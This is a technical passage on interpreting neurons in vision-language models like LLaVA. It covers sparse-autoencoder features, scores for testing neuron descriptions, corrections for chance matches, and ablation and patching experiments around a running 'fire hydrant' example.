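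The score thus matches people's judgments of which images look alike, which isn't quite the same as whether the images share a concept. A feature that responds to hydrants in photographs, drawings and printed words would probably score lower than one that responds only to close-up photographs of hydrants, though a search for multimodal neurons should rank the first feature higher.

Greater sparsity raised the score but made the reconstruction worse. The April 2025 version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives these figures for CLIP's last layer:

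| Features active at once | Average score | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

Width had a less uniform effect. In the better of the two autoencoder types, the highest score in CLIP's last layer was 0.82 when the autoencoder had as many features as the layer has numbers, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The average rose from 0.16 to 0.23 at four times the width, then fell to 0.13 at 64 times the width. A very wide autoencoder therefore has a greater number of focused features, but also many poor ones.

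The original units scored only about 0.01, but this doesn't rule out finding selective feed-forward neurons. Pach and colleagues compared their features with single numbers in the residual stream or in CLIP's final output, where no activation function acts on each number individually. The score also penalises units that are rarely near their minimum. If a unit ranges from −4 to 4 and is usually near 0, a typical image has a rescaled activation of about 0.5. The many pairs of typical images then outweigh the few pairs with strong activations, so the score is close to the average similarity of all images. This probably explains why the original units all had nearly the same score.

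### Steering LLaVA through a feature

Pach and colleagues also placed an autoencoder between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA 1.5. They fixed one feature at a chosen value for every image patch and passed the reconstructed vectors to the unchanged connector and language model. When they gave the model a white image and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" feature made the poem about the attributes of pencils and eventually about pencils themselves.

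For 100 features, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether steering could add a concept without derailing the answer, and remove one without damaging descriptions of unrelated images. The table compares the features with difference-in-means directions, in percent of outputs:

| Test | Autoencoder feature | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Concept added | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Prompt still followed | 85.8 | 66.2 |
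| Both | 42.4 | 35.8 |
| Concept removed | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Unrelated concept kept | 81.4 | 38.7 |
| Both | 52.5 | 33.3 |

The results for removing concepts are more convincing than those for adding them. The features and difference in means removed the concept equally often, but the features did far less damage elsewhere. Difference in means added concepts successfully slightly more often and disrupted more answers, but this might only reflect a stronger intervention.

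Even a narrow feature can have a broad effect. A feature for golden retrievers could trigger any dog-related output, while some features had no clear effect. The experiment also changes what the language model receives from CLIP, so it doesn't locate the neurons inside the language model that process pencils or dogs.

### When "neuron" means an autoencoder feature

*NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the visual tokens in layer 8 of a multimodal model and, like Pach and colleagues, calls each feature a "neuron". It sorts these features into 64 groups and strengthens the groups that seem relevant to a question. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on CV-Bench, a set of visual questions, rose from 78.5% to 81.6%. LLaVA 1.6 gained 12.1 points on spatial relations but lost 8.3 on counting.

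None of this identifies neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Qwen or LLaVA. NeuronEye also trains extra components that select and inject the features, so its gains don't show that the original model relied on those features.

A reader can usually spot this usage by checking whether the paper trains an encoder and a decoder. The number of units is another clue. LLaVA 1.5 7B has 11,008 feed-forward neurons per layer, whereas Pach and colleagues chose 65,536 features for the autoencoder they used for steering.

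### Cleaner features or parts of the model

Learned features are often easier to interpret than neurons, as the "red" example and the two-word phrases suggest. But they belong to a second model that reconstructs the original activations incompletely. An autoencoder of the same type and width as the one used for steering, trained on whole-image vectors from the same CLIP layer, reproduced 76.6% of the variance. Researchers can add the missing part back as an error term, but Arora and colleagues point out that such terms are uninterpretable. Neurons are part of the original model, so a researcher can set one to zero without any reconstruction and know exactly which part was removed.

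The dictionary also depends on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point, and counted the features that appeared in both:

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, matching a single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

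Most features in each dictionary didn't recur. In the smallest dictionary, more than three quarters of the recurring features were close copies of neurons. In the largest, slightly more than half of the recurring features were not close copies, so transcoders may find some stable patterns that no single neuron represents. These results come from text and from transcoders, so the proportions may differ for autoencoders trained on visual tokens.

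Part of the difference in clarity comes from weak activations. Neuron-like features fired about a third as often as the neurons they matched. When Shabalin and Piotrowski considered only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over the full range they were clearly harder to interpret. They recommend keeping only the 64 or so strongest neurons in a layer at each position, and treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. This makes the comparison fairer, but ignores any information in the weaker activations.

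A practical order for a hydrant study is to test single neurons first, then train probes on the best two, four, eight and so on, and measure each probe on new street scenes. If accuracy keeps rising as neurons are added, the concept is probably spread over several of them. The researcher can then look for candidate neurons that the first search missed by finding a small set whose weighted sum approximates an autoencoder feature for hydrants. The researcher still needs to measure each candidate's responses to hydrants, post boxes and bollards.

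## Describing a neuron in words and testing the description

When a search finds a neuron that activates for fire hydrants, the label "fire hydrant" is only a guess about what the neuron responds to. The neuron may also fire for post boxes, or only for red hydrants. A label is useful if it predicts the neuron's activations on new inputs, high where the label applies and low elsewhere. According to *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), earlier description methods leave out this check and so can't establish whether a neuron encodes the stated concept.

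Xu and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons in LLaVA 1.5 by extending a method from 2023. The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described neurons of the text model GPT-2 XL and then predicted their activations from the descriptions.

### Sorting LLaVA's neurons

The researchers ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model, all taken from LLaVA's own training data. They sorted each neuron's top 50 image-text pairs by two counts:

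| Type of pair | More than 4 visual tokens above 2 | More than 2 text tokens above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Yes | No |
| Text | No | Yes |
| Multimodal | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown | No | No |

The neuron's probability for each of the four types is the share of its pairs that are of that type. A neuron with 30 visual, 15 multimodal and 5 unknown pairs has a 60% probability of being visual.

These counts can exclude small objects and short names. If a hydrant covers only four patches, the pair can't count as visual, however strongly the neuron responds to them. Likewise, a pair can't count as text if only two word pieces are active. A selective neuron could therefore be classed as "unknown", a group that Xu and colleagues suggest may be redundant.

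They repeated the sorting on InternVL 2.5 8B, which has 458,752 feed-forward neurons. This table gives the share of neurons whose probability for one type exceeds 80%:

| Type | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |

The researchers suggest that InternVL has more visual neurons because its developers emphasized images and video more. The fixed thresholds could also explain part of the difference, since activations in the two models may be on different scales.

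### From activations to a description

GPT-4o writes the descriptions. For text, the prompt lists every token with its activation, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10. For images, the researchers instead lay a mask over each image that is more transparent where the neuron is more active, because GPT-4o doesn't divide images into the same patches as LLaVA. GPT-4o receives eight worked examples, followed by five inputs for the neuron it is describing.

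In one case, all five images showed indoor scenes. GPT-4o wrote "things related to indoor settings or rooms" when given the plain images and "things related to lamps" when given the masked versions. The second description fits the active patches much better.

The researchers test a description by using it to predict the neuron's activations. For a new image, Grounded SAM 2, a model that finds objects from text, outlines the described object. Patches inside the outline get a predicted activation of 1 and all others 0. For text, GPT-4o predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relation.

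For each type, they tested 800 neurons that clearly belonged to it. GPT-4o saw the pairs ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 by activation, and the scoring used those ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote descriptions from five random pairs:

| Model | Type of neuron | Description from top pairs | Description from random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
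| LLaVA 1.5 | Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Visual | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Text | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Multimodal | 0.185 | 0.154 |

### How little the descriptions predict

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a linear prediction accounts for. In LLaVA, that share is 2.6% for a visual neuron with an average score and 5.8% for a text neuron with an average score. The paper's illustrated examples score much higher than average. Three visual neurons, whose descriptions concern groups of people, roads and desserts, score between 0.31 and 0.66.

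Some of the shortfall comes from the simulator. Suppose a hydrant covers 4 of 100 patches, and the neuron's activations are 10, 2, 2 and 2 on those patches and 0 elsewhere. An outline that covers exactly those four patches still gets a correlation of only 0.75, because it predicts the same value for all four. Grounded SAM 2 may also outline the wrong region when given a vague phrase such as "concept related to lamps". Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap between 0.160 and 1.

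The comparison with random pairs is more worrying because they give GPT-4o much less information about what the neuron prefers, yet the score for visual neurons falls only from 0.160 to 0.140. Much of the score may therefore come from something that many neurons share, such as higher activations on objects than on empty background. Scoring each neuron with another neuron's description would test this, but Xu and colleagues don't report this control.

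For multimodal neurons, the score is the average of the visual and text correlations, which can hide the fact that a description fits only one modality.

Poor predictions are also common in text-only models. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and then used each description to sort 20 held-out text passages by whether they activated the neuron. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 56.5% of the time for an ordinary dense model and 86.6% for a model built to keep few neurons active at once. This suggests that a low score often reflects the neuron itself, which may have no short description.

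### The "pets" neuron

Whether a label passes a test also depends on which score the test uses. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores from the literature and from standard statistics. They treat each score as a comparison between two lists, one with the neuron's activation on every input and one recording whether the label fits that input.

Their introductory example has six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires for the first three, so the right label is "pet". Three scores rate four possible labels as follows:

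| Label | "Recall" | "Precision" | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on images of pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. Only intersection over union (IoU), here the overlap between the images that activate the neuron and those that fit the label, is higher for "pet" than for all the other labels.

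The quotation marks are there because the paper defines these terms from the neuron's side. The neuron's activity is the truth, and the label is the prediction. Someone who uses the neuron as a hydrant detector would do the reverse, and the two terms swap places:

| Question | Name in the paper | Usual name for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the inputs that activate the neuron fit the label? | Recall | Precision |
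| What share of the inputs that fit the label activate the neuron? | Precision | Recall |

A reader who overlooks this will draw the opposite conclusion about which score favours broad labels.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into a general test by damaging a correct label in two ways and checking whether the score falls each time, as a sound score should. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates one that is too broad.

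The researchers ran the tests on vision and language models in eight settings and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. The simulated concepts ranged from about half of all inputs to one in 10,000. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every test:

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, and area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) with the neuron as truth |
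| Failed on missing labels | "Precision", mean activation difference, and the detector versions of ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy |
| Failed on extra labels | "Recall", ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy with the neuron as truth, and Pearson correlation on top and random inputs |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, and Spearman rank correlation on all inputs or on top and random inputs |
| Borderline | Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), and the detector version of AUPRC |

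F1 is the harmonic mean of "recall" and "precision". It always orders labels the same way as IoU, so reporting both adds nothing.

Rare concepts cause most of the failures. If a concept appears in one of 10,000 inputs, a label that applies to no inputs is 99.99% accurate. When the researchers replaced the random changes with real categories, such as a broader class for each object, nearly all scores gave the same result.

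Average precision (AP), a common way to compute AUPRC, needs care because it has two versions, and only one clearly passes. That version sorts inputs by how well they fit the label and checks whether the neuron fires. The other, which a search for hydrant neurons usually uses, sorts inputs by activation and checks whether they show hydrants. It is borderline because it passed on real neurons and failed only in the simulation where the concept appeared in about half of the inputs.

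The reason is simple to work out. Suppose a perfect neuron fires on a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, and the extra-labels test raises the share with the label to $2\gamma$. The active inputs come first and all have the label, which gives half of the labels a precision of 1. The other half lie among the tied, inactive inputs, where precision is $2\gamma$. The result is

$$\text{AP} = \tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 2\gamma = \tfrac12+\gamma$$

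The score falls from 1 to 0.51 for a concept that appears in 1% of inputs, but it stays at 1 for a concept that appears in half of them because the label now fits every input.

Matched stimulus sets are often split evenly between two concepts. If half of the images show hydrants and half show post boxes, the label "street furniture" fits every image, so every neuron has an average precision of 1 for that label. Showing that the label is wrong for a neuron also requires images without street furniture.

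The researchers also compared the scores on neurons whose concepts they already knew, mostly from the last layer of classifiers. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct pairs of neuron and label above incorrect ones. Pearson correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC with the neuron as truth at 0.84. IoU and F1 reached 0.81, mean activation difference 0.70, detector AUPRC 0.69 and "recall" 0.67. Last-layer neurons may differ from those in the middle of LLaVA, so this ranking is less certain than the failures on rare concepts.

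Adding a constant to every activation changes cosine similarity, a flaw that neither of the first two tests covers. In one model, adding 1 to every activation lowered cosine similarity's result in this comparison from about 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores stayed the same. Pearson correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the average first.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

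The same weaknesses affect studies of hydrant neurons. Suppose 1% of inputs show a hydrant, half of the hydrants are red, and 3% of inputs show street furniture of some kind, including all the hydrants. A neuron has an activation of 1 on every hydrant and 0 on everything else:

| Score | "Red hydrant" | "Fire hydrant" | "Street furniture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
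| Mean activation difference | 0.995 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.57 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 |

The first score uses only inputs that activate the neuron. For example, people might look through its top images and judge whether the label fits. This score can't rule out the label "street furniture", because it excludes any images of bollards that don't activate the neuron.

Scoring only on top-activating samples creates the same bias even if the score itself is sound. Xu and colleagues use a correlation, which passes the tests on a full set of inputs, but they compute it on pairs from each neuron's top 20. If those images show hydrants on otherwise empty pavements, Grounded SAM 2 will outline the same patches for "fire hydrant" and "street furniture", so both labels will get the same score. Their scores, though low, may therefore still be too high for labels that are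 too broad.

Adding a few random inputs doesn't make the test as reliable as using the full data. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed the correlation on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, it fell after the extra-labels change for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% on the full data.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the 2023 GPT-2 scores to explain how a wrong description can score well. Each score was based on five texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random texts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that the five random texts include one, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score.

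They then tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, using new sentences chosen to expose both kinds of error. Only 64% of the sentences that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron fitted the description. The average F1 was 0.56. Descriptions taken from other neurons had an F1 of 0, so the original descriptions did contain information about their neurons. But the original scores didn't show which descriptions were better, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1. OpenAI had warned that high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

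Mean activation difference, which is the same quantity as the activation contrast, has the opposite bias. In the table it gives "red hydrant" 0.995 and "fire hydrant" 1, a gap that a little noise could reverse. The gap is small because the yellow hydrants, which count as inputs without the concept "red hydrant", are too few to raise that group's average noticeably.

Tests on generated images usually have this problem too. The positives are pictures made from a prompt such as "a red fire hydrant", and the negatives are ordinary photographs, some of which contain unlabelled hydrants. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such tests therefore tend to use scores that missing labels don't affect, and these scores favour narrow labels. The method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, which keeps the concept with the highest average activation on generated pictures, has a similar bias. One remedy is to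 use generated images to measure how often the neuron activates on images that fit the label, and labelled photographs to measure how often the images that activate it fit the label.

### Ranking neurons and judging labels

A score can be good enough for ranking neurons against a fixed label but misleading for judging a label, which requires comparing it with other labels for the same neuron.

Activation contrast is reasonable for making a shortlist, once it accounts for each neuron's usual spread. All neurons are compared on the same images, so none gains from a rarer label. In the example above, a second neuron that fires for all street furniture would have a contrast of 0.98 for "fire hydrant", just below the first neuron's 1. Both would make the shortlist, and their correlations, 1 for the first neuron and 0.57 for the second, would then distinguish them.

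Matched sets make the contrast more useful for judging labels. If hydrants appear in half of the images, labelling only the red ones lowers the contrast from 1 to 0.67, a drop that is easy to detect.

A high rank does not show that a neuron's label is accurate. The top-ranked hydrant neuron in a model could have a correlation of only 0.2 with hydrants if every other neuron has a lower one. A paper that reports only the top ten neurons should therefore give their scores on new inputs.

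### How many neurons pass by chance

LLaVA 1.5 7B has so many neurons that some will appear to match any label. If a neuron's contrast is pure noise with a normal distribution, the probability that it lies more than four standard deviations above zero is about 0.0000317. The expected number of such neurons is

$$352{,}256\times 0.0000317\approx 11$$

The standard deviation here measures how much the contrast would vary between stimulus sets of the same size. A search for 80 concepts would produce about 890 of these false matches. Counting strong negative contrasts as well doubles both numbers. Keeping the chance of any false match for a single concept to 5% would require a threshold of about 5.1 standard deviations. Real activations often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so even this threshold may be too low for small samples.

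Testing on new images removes most false matches. Of 11 noise neurons, only about 0.25 on average would exceed even two standard deviations in a second, independent set. Real hydrant neurons will usually score somewhat lower the second time too, because the search favours neurons whose scores on the first images were raised by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, so a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown.

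Shuffling the labels gives a threshold that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "hydrant" and "no hydrant", repeats the whole search, and records the highest score of any neuron. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value for a neuron found with the real labels is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles whose highest score is at least as high}}{B+1}$$

Using the highest score from each shuffle accounts for the number of neurons searched. If the images come in matched pairs, the researcher should swap the labels only within pairs. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The shuffles can reuse the recorded activations without running the model again.

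### What an untrained model can do

Shuffling the labels tests whether a neuron's activation is related to the presence of hydrants. It doesn't show that the model learned to represent hydrants, because even a model with random weights can pass on information already in the input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test in which linear classifiers were trained on the activations of the language model BERT to recognise whether film reviews were positive or negative. The classifiers did better than chance at every layer, but their results were not statistically significantly different from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights at any layer.

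A description can score well even when the feature it describes was not learned in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe. These results are for autoencoder features, so raw neurons still have to be tested separately.

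The problem could be serious in LLaVA, whose language model receives visual tokens from an encoder that already distinguishes many objects. A neuron with random weights computes a random combination of the numbers in those tokens, and a few of the 352,256 such combinations may separate hydrants from post boxes quite well. The useful control therefore randomises only the language model and keeps the trained encoder and connector. Heap and colleagues kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix when they drew new weights, which makes the comparison fairer. Randomising only the feed-forward block that contains the neuron tests only whether that block's trained weights add anything to what earlier layers provide.

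### How many inputs a test needs

A collection of 100,000 photographs can be too small to test a label for a rare object. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a measured score can lie from its true value. For IoU, only the inputs that activate the neuron or fit the label count. If there are $n$ of these and $K$ candidate labels, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, all the errors stay below

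$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100 such inputs and $\delta$ = 0.05, the limit is 0.14 for one label chosen in advance and 0.23 for the best of 1,000 labels. With 1,000 such inputs, the limit for the best of 1,000 labels falls to 0.07. Actual errors are usually smaller than these limits, but an IoU of 0.4 for "fire hydrant" and 0.3 for "post box" could easily appear in the opposite order in a sample of 100.

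Accuracy failed both label tests, so it isn't a good choice, even though it needed the fewest inputs for a precise estimate in their simulations.

Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of plausible labels instead of just one. They repeatedly resample the images, run the labelling method on each sample, and use the variation in the results to build a set that should include the right label with a chosen probability. If the set includes both "fire hydrant" and "post box", researchers need more images to distinguish between them.

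### A protocol for testing a label

These steps apply to a neuron that a search has already selected, with "fire hydrant" as the proposed label. Nobody has tested the protocol as a whole.

1. **Write down the claim.** Before looking at new activations, decide whether toy hydrants, drawings and the printed name count. Choose Pearson correlation and IoU as the scores, and fix the activation threshold that IoU needs.

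2. **Use held-out inputs.** Take photographs that played no part in finding or describing the neuron, ideally from another collection. Include weak and zero activations as well as strong ones. If the set contains extra top images, weight them down. For example, 50 images drawn from the top 1,000 should each count 20 times, and 50 drawn from the other 99,000 should each count 1,980 times.

3. **Compare sibling concepts.** Score the narrower label "red hydrant", the broader label "street furniture", and neighbours such as "post box" and "bollard" on the same inputs. "Fire hydrant" should beat each of them by more than the difference varies when the images are resampled. Bouanani and colleagues, who use similar images with weak activations to sharpen descriptions, also report their results on held-out data.

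4. **Shuffle the labels.** Repeat the original search at least 100 times with shuffled labels and compare the highest scores. Then score the description of a different, randomly chosen neuron on the held-out inputs. If it does nearly as well as "fire hydrant", the score mostly reflects something the neurons have in common.

5. **Repeat the search in an untrained language model.** Keep the encoder and connector, draw several sets of random weights, and select the best neuron each time. The real neuron should clearly outscore all of them on the held-out inputs.

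6. **Score each modality separately.** Use photographs without the name in the prompt, and sentences without an image. Report both results with their error ranges. A multimodal label has to pass on both.

A broader name, such as "street furniture", may still fit a neuron that fails the third step. But the researcher would be choosing that name after seeing the held-out results, so testing it requires new images.

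## Testing whether the neurons change what the model says

A neuron may have no influence on the caption even if its label still fits new photographs. Researchers can test for influence by changing the neuron's activation while the model runs and comparing the outputs. They did this by ablating neurons in the 2023 studies, and Wang and colleagues did it by suppressing fuzzy-set neurons.

A neuron's effect on the output doesn't show what the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that is active before any animal name can make the model more likely to output "dog" without detecting dogs.

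A neuron may also detect a concept even if removing it has no effect. Suppose two neurons both detect dogs, and a later neuron promotes "dog" if at least one of them is active. Removing either detector alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the word disappear. A study therefore needs both activation tests and interventions.

### Zero or the average

Setting an activation to zero is simple, but zero may be an unusual value for that neuron. For example, a neuron might have an average activation of 1.5 on all patches and 2 on hydrants. Zeroing it on a hydrant removes the full 2, including the 1.5 that is typical of all patches. Replacing its activation with 1.5 removes only the 0.5 that is specific to hydrants. The replacement average should come from matched photographs without hydrants, because an average over hydrant photographs would leave nearly the whole hydrant signal in place.

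This choice matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both methods to text models on tests of grammar. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama, so the two methods may agree there as well, but running both takes little extra compute.

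### Which positions, and how many neurons

Replacing a neuron's activation only at the visual tokens tests whether its output there affects the caption. Replacing it only at the text positions tests whether the neuron influences word choice. Replacing it at both usually has a larger effect but does not distinguish between the two roles.

The choice of text positions to change matters for a name like "fire hydrant", which can appear late in a caption. *GrAInS* (2025), which presents a method for steering models, notes that a change at the last position of the prompt nudges only one next-token prediction. A change at every step stays active as the model generates more text. In the caption "a man sitting on the grass next to a red fire hydrant", a change at the last prompt position would mainly affect the first word, "a".

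Testing one neuron at a time is precise but misses redundant detectors. Testing a group can reveal them, but the group may include a neuron that every output depends on. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked LLaVA 1.5's units by the size of their activations and switched off the highest ones. Switching off five feed-forward neurons, three near the start of the language model and two near the end, stopped the model from producing meaningful text. The same five neurons had this effect for all ten kinds of object tested, including dogs, cars and cups.

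If a "dog" group contained those five neurons, switching it off would remove the word "dog" from the captions along with everything else. Comparing the group with random neurons wouldn't expose the mistake, because Lu and colleagues found that switching off five random neurons had almost no effect. It is safer to start with one neuron, enlarge the group in small steps, and check the full output each time.

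### Removing, amplifying or copying

Amplification multiplies a neuron's activation, for example by 3. If "fire hydrant" then appears in captions of streets without hydrants, the neuron can push the model towards the phrase, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on that neuron. Zhang and colleagues add that finding a suitable factor often takes trial and error, and that changing a polysemantic neuron can have side effects. Results are more believable when the factor keeps the activation within the range seen on real photographs.

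Activation patching replaces an activation with one copied from another input, which avoids choosing an arbitrary value. In a well-known text experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model was much less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored one internal state at a time from the run without noise and measured how much of the lost probability of "Seattle" returned.

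A researcher can test candidate neurons for "fire hydrant" using a photograph of a hydrant and a copy with the hydrant edited out. The researcher runs the model on the edited copy but sets those neurons to the activations they had on the original, at the same visual tokens. If "fire hydrant" becomes more likely, the neurons can supply part of the missing information. Running the model on the original with the neurons' activations from the edited copy tests whether the model needs those neurons to say "fire hydrant".

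An unrelated photograph of a hydrant is a poor source because the copied activations carry everything that differs between the two pictures. Copying would transfer information about the photograph's street, and the hydrant's activations might end up at patches that show sky in the other picture.

### Measuring the effect on "fire hydrant"

The first token is a poor measure of a multi-token concept. The probability of the whole phrase is a product:

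$$P(\text{fire hydrant}) = P(\text{fire}\mid\text{context})\times P(\text{hydrant}\mid\text{context, fire})$$

The researcher supplies the caption up to "next to a red", followed by "fire hydrant", and reads both probabilities from one run. If the tokenizer splits "hydrant" further, the product gets more factors. Two invented neurons, T and U, show why this matters:

| | "fire" | "hydrant" after "fire" | Whole phrase |
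|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| T removed | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| U removed | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

U has ten times the effect of T when measured by the first token alone. T matters slightly more when measured by the whole phrase, because without it the model tends to follow "fire" with another word, such as "engine".

The phrase can also become less likely because the model switches to another name for the same object. If it writes "red hydrant" instead of "red fire hydrant", it has still recognised the hydrant. The test should therefore add the probabilities of the object's common names.

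Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem. The researcher asks "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" about photographs with and without one. But if removing the neurons reduces "yes" answers from 90% to 60% on the hydrant photographs, those neurons may just have favoured the word "yes". The researcher can check this by asking about post boxes in photographs of post boxes, where "yes" answers would fall too. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" is more informative than its answer, because LLaVA 1.5 can say "yes" every time, as it did in the test with absent lamps.

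The third option is to let the model write captions freely and have another model judge whether each one mentions a hydrant. The judge's prompt shouldn't reveal which captions come from the altered model, and a person should check a sample of the judgments. The altered model might also fail to mention a hydrant because it is producing gibberish, so this measure needs a separate check that the captions still make sense.

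Lu and colleagues combine CLIPScore with perplexity, which rises when the model assigns the text low probability. When they switched off about 17% of the vision encoder's units, the CLIPScore for dog photographs fell to roughly the level of unrelated captions, while perplexity rose only from 2.2 to 7.3. Switching off the five critical neurons raised perplexity to about 8,800. The combination isn't foolproof, because some captions contained unintelligible fragments while perplexity was still low.

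### Controls

The usual control is to alter random neurons, which can also have a large effect. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, replacing the top 1% of units with average values lowered performance by 7.88%, while replacing random units lowered it by 5.82%. Without the control, the whole 7.88% drop would seem to come from the selected units.

For each hydrant neuron, the control should be a neuron in the same layer that is about equally active on the same photographs and positions. An even better control matches the size of the hydrant neuron's contribution to the residual stream, which is its activation times the length of its output weights. Repeating the test with many sets of control neurons shows how much the effect varies by chance.

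A set of neurons may affect the model's output clearly more than random neurons do and still have nothing to do with the concept. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five text models for the components behind six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions. For most tasks, removing the selected attention heads and feed-forward blocks did more damage than removing random sets of the same size and composition. But removing the set selected for a different task did almost as much damage. With one search method, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set.

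Sets of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. With the same search method, typically only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were also selected for at least half of the examples. A group chosen over many photographs may therefore leave out most of the neurons that matter for any one photograph. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zero and average replacement.

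A hydrant study should apply the same test to other objects. This invented example shows the average probability of each phrase and the accuracy on general questions about images:

| Neurons replaced | "Fire hydrant", photograph | "Post box", photograph | "Fire hydrant", text only | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 20 hydrant neurons | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 65% |
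| 20 matched random neurons | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 20 post box neurons | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 64% |

Replacing the hydrant neurons lowers "fire hydrant" by 0.26, compared with 0.04 for the post box neurons. Li and Subramani call the difference, 0.22, a specificity gap. A gap near zero would suggest that both groups of neurons do something general, such as naming objects in a street.

The text-only column gives results for sentences without an image, such as "The firefighters connected their hose to the nearest". The hydrant neurons barely affect how the model completes these sentences. They may well activate on the words "fire hydrant", but the results support a claim about their effect on the model's output only when it is given a photograph.

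### Attribution for words and pictures in 2024

Some multimodal models generate images as well as text. In 2024, Fang and colleagues studied whether the same neurons in two such models, GILL and NExT-GPT, help produce both the word for a concept, such as "dog", and an image of it. For text, they combined each neuron's relative activation with a contribution score much like that of Pan and colleagues, which is based on the unembedding matrix.

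The score for pictures doesn't use the vocabulary. A segmentation model outlines the dog in the generated picture, and a second tool estimates how much each number in the language model's final vector contributed to that region. A neuron's score depends on how much the neuron adds to the numbers that contributed most. In GILL, the top neurons for words and for pictures overlapped only partly.

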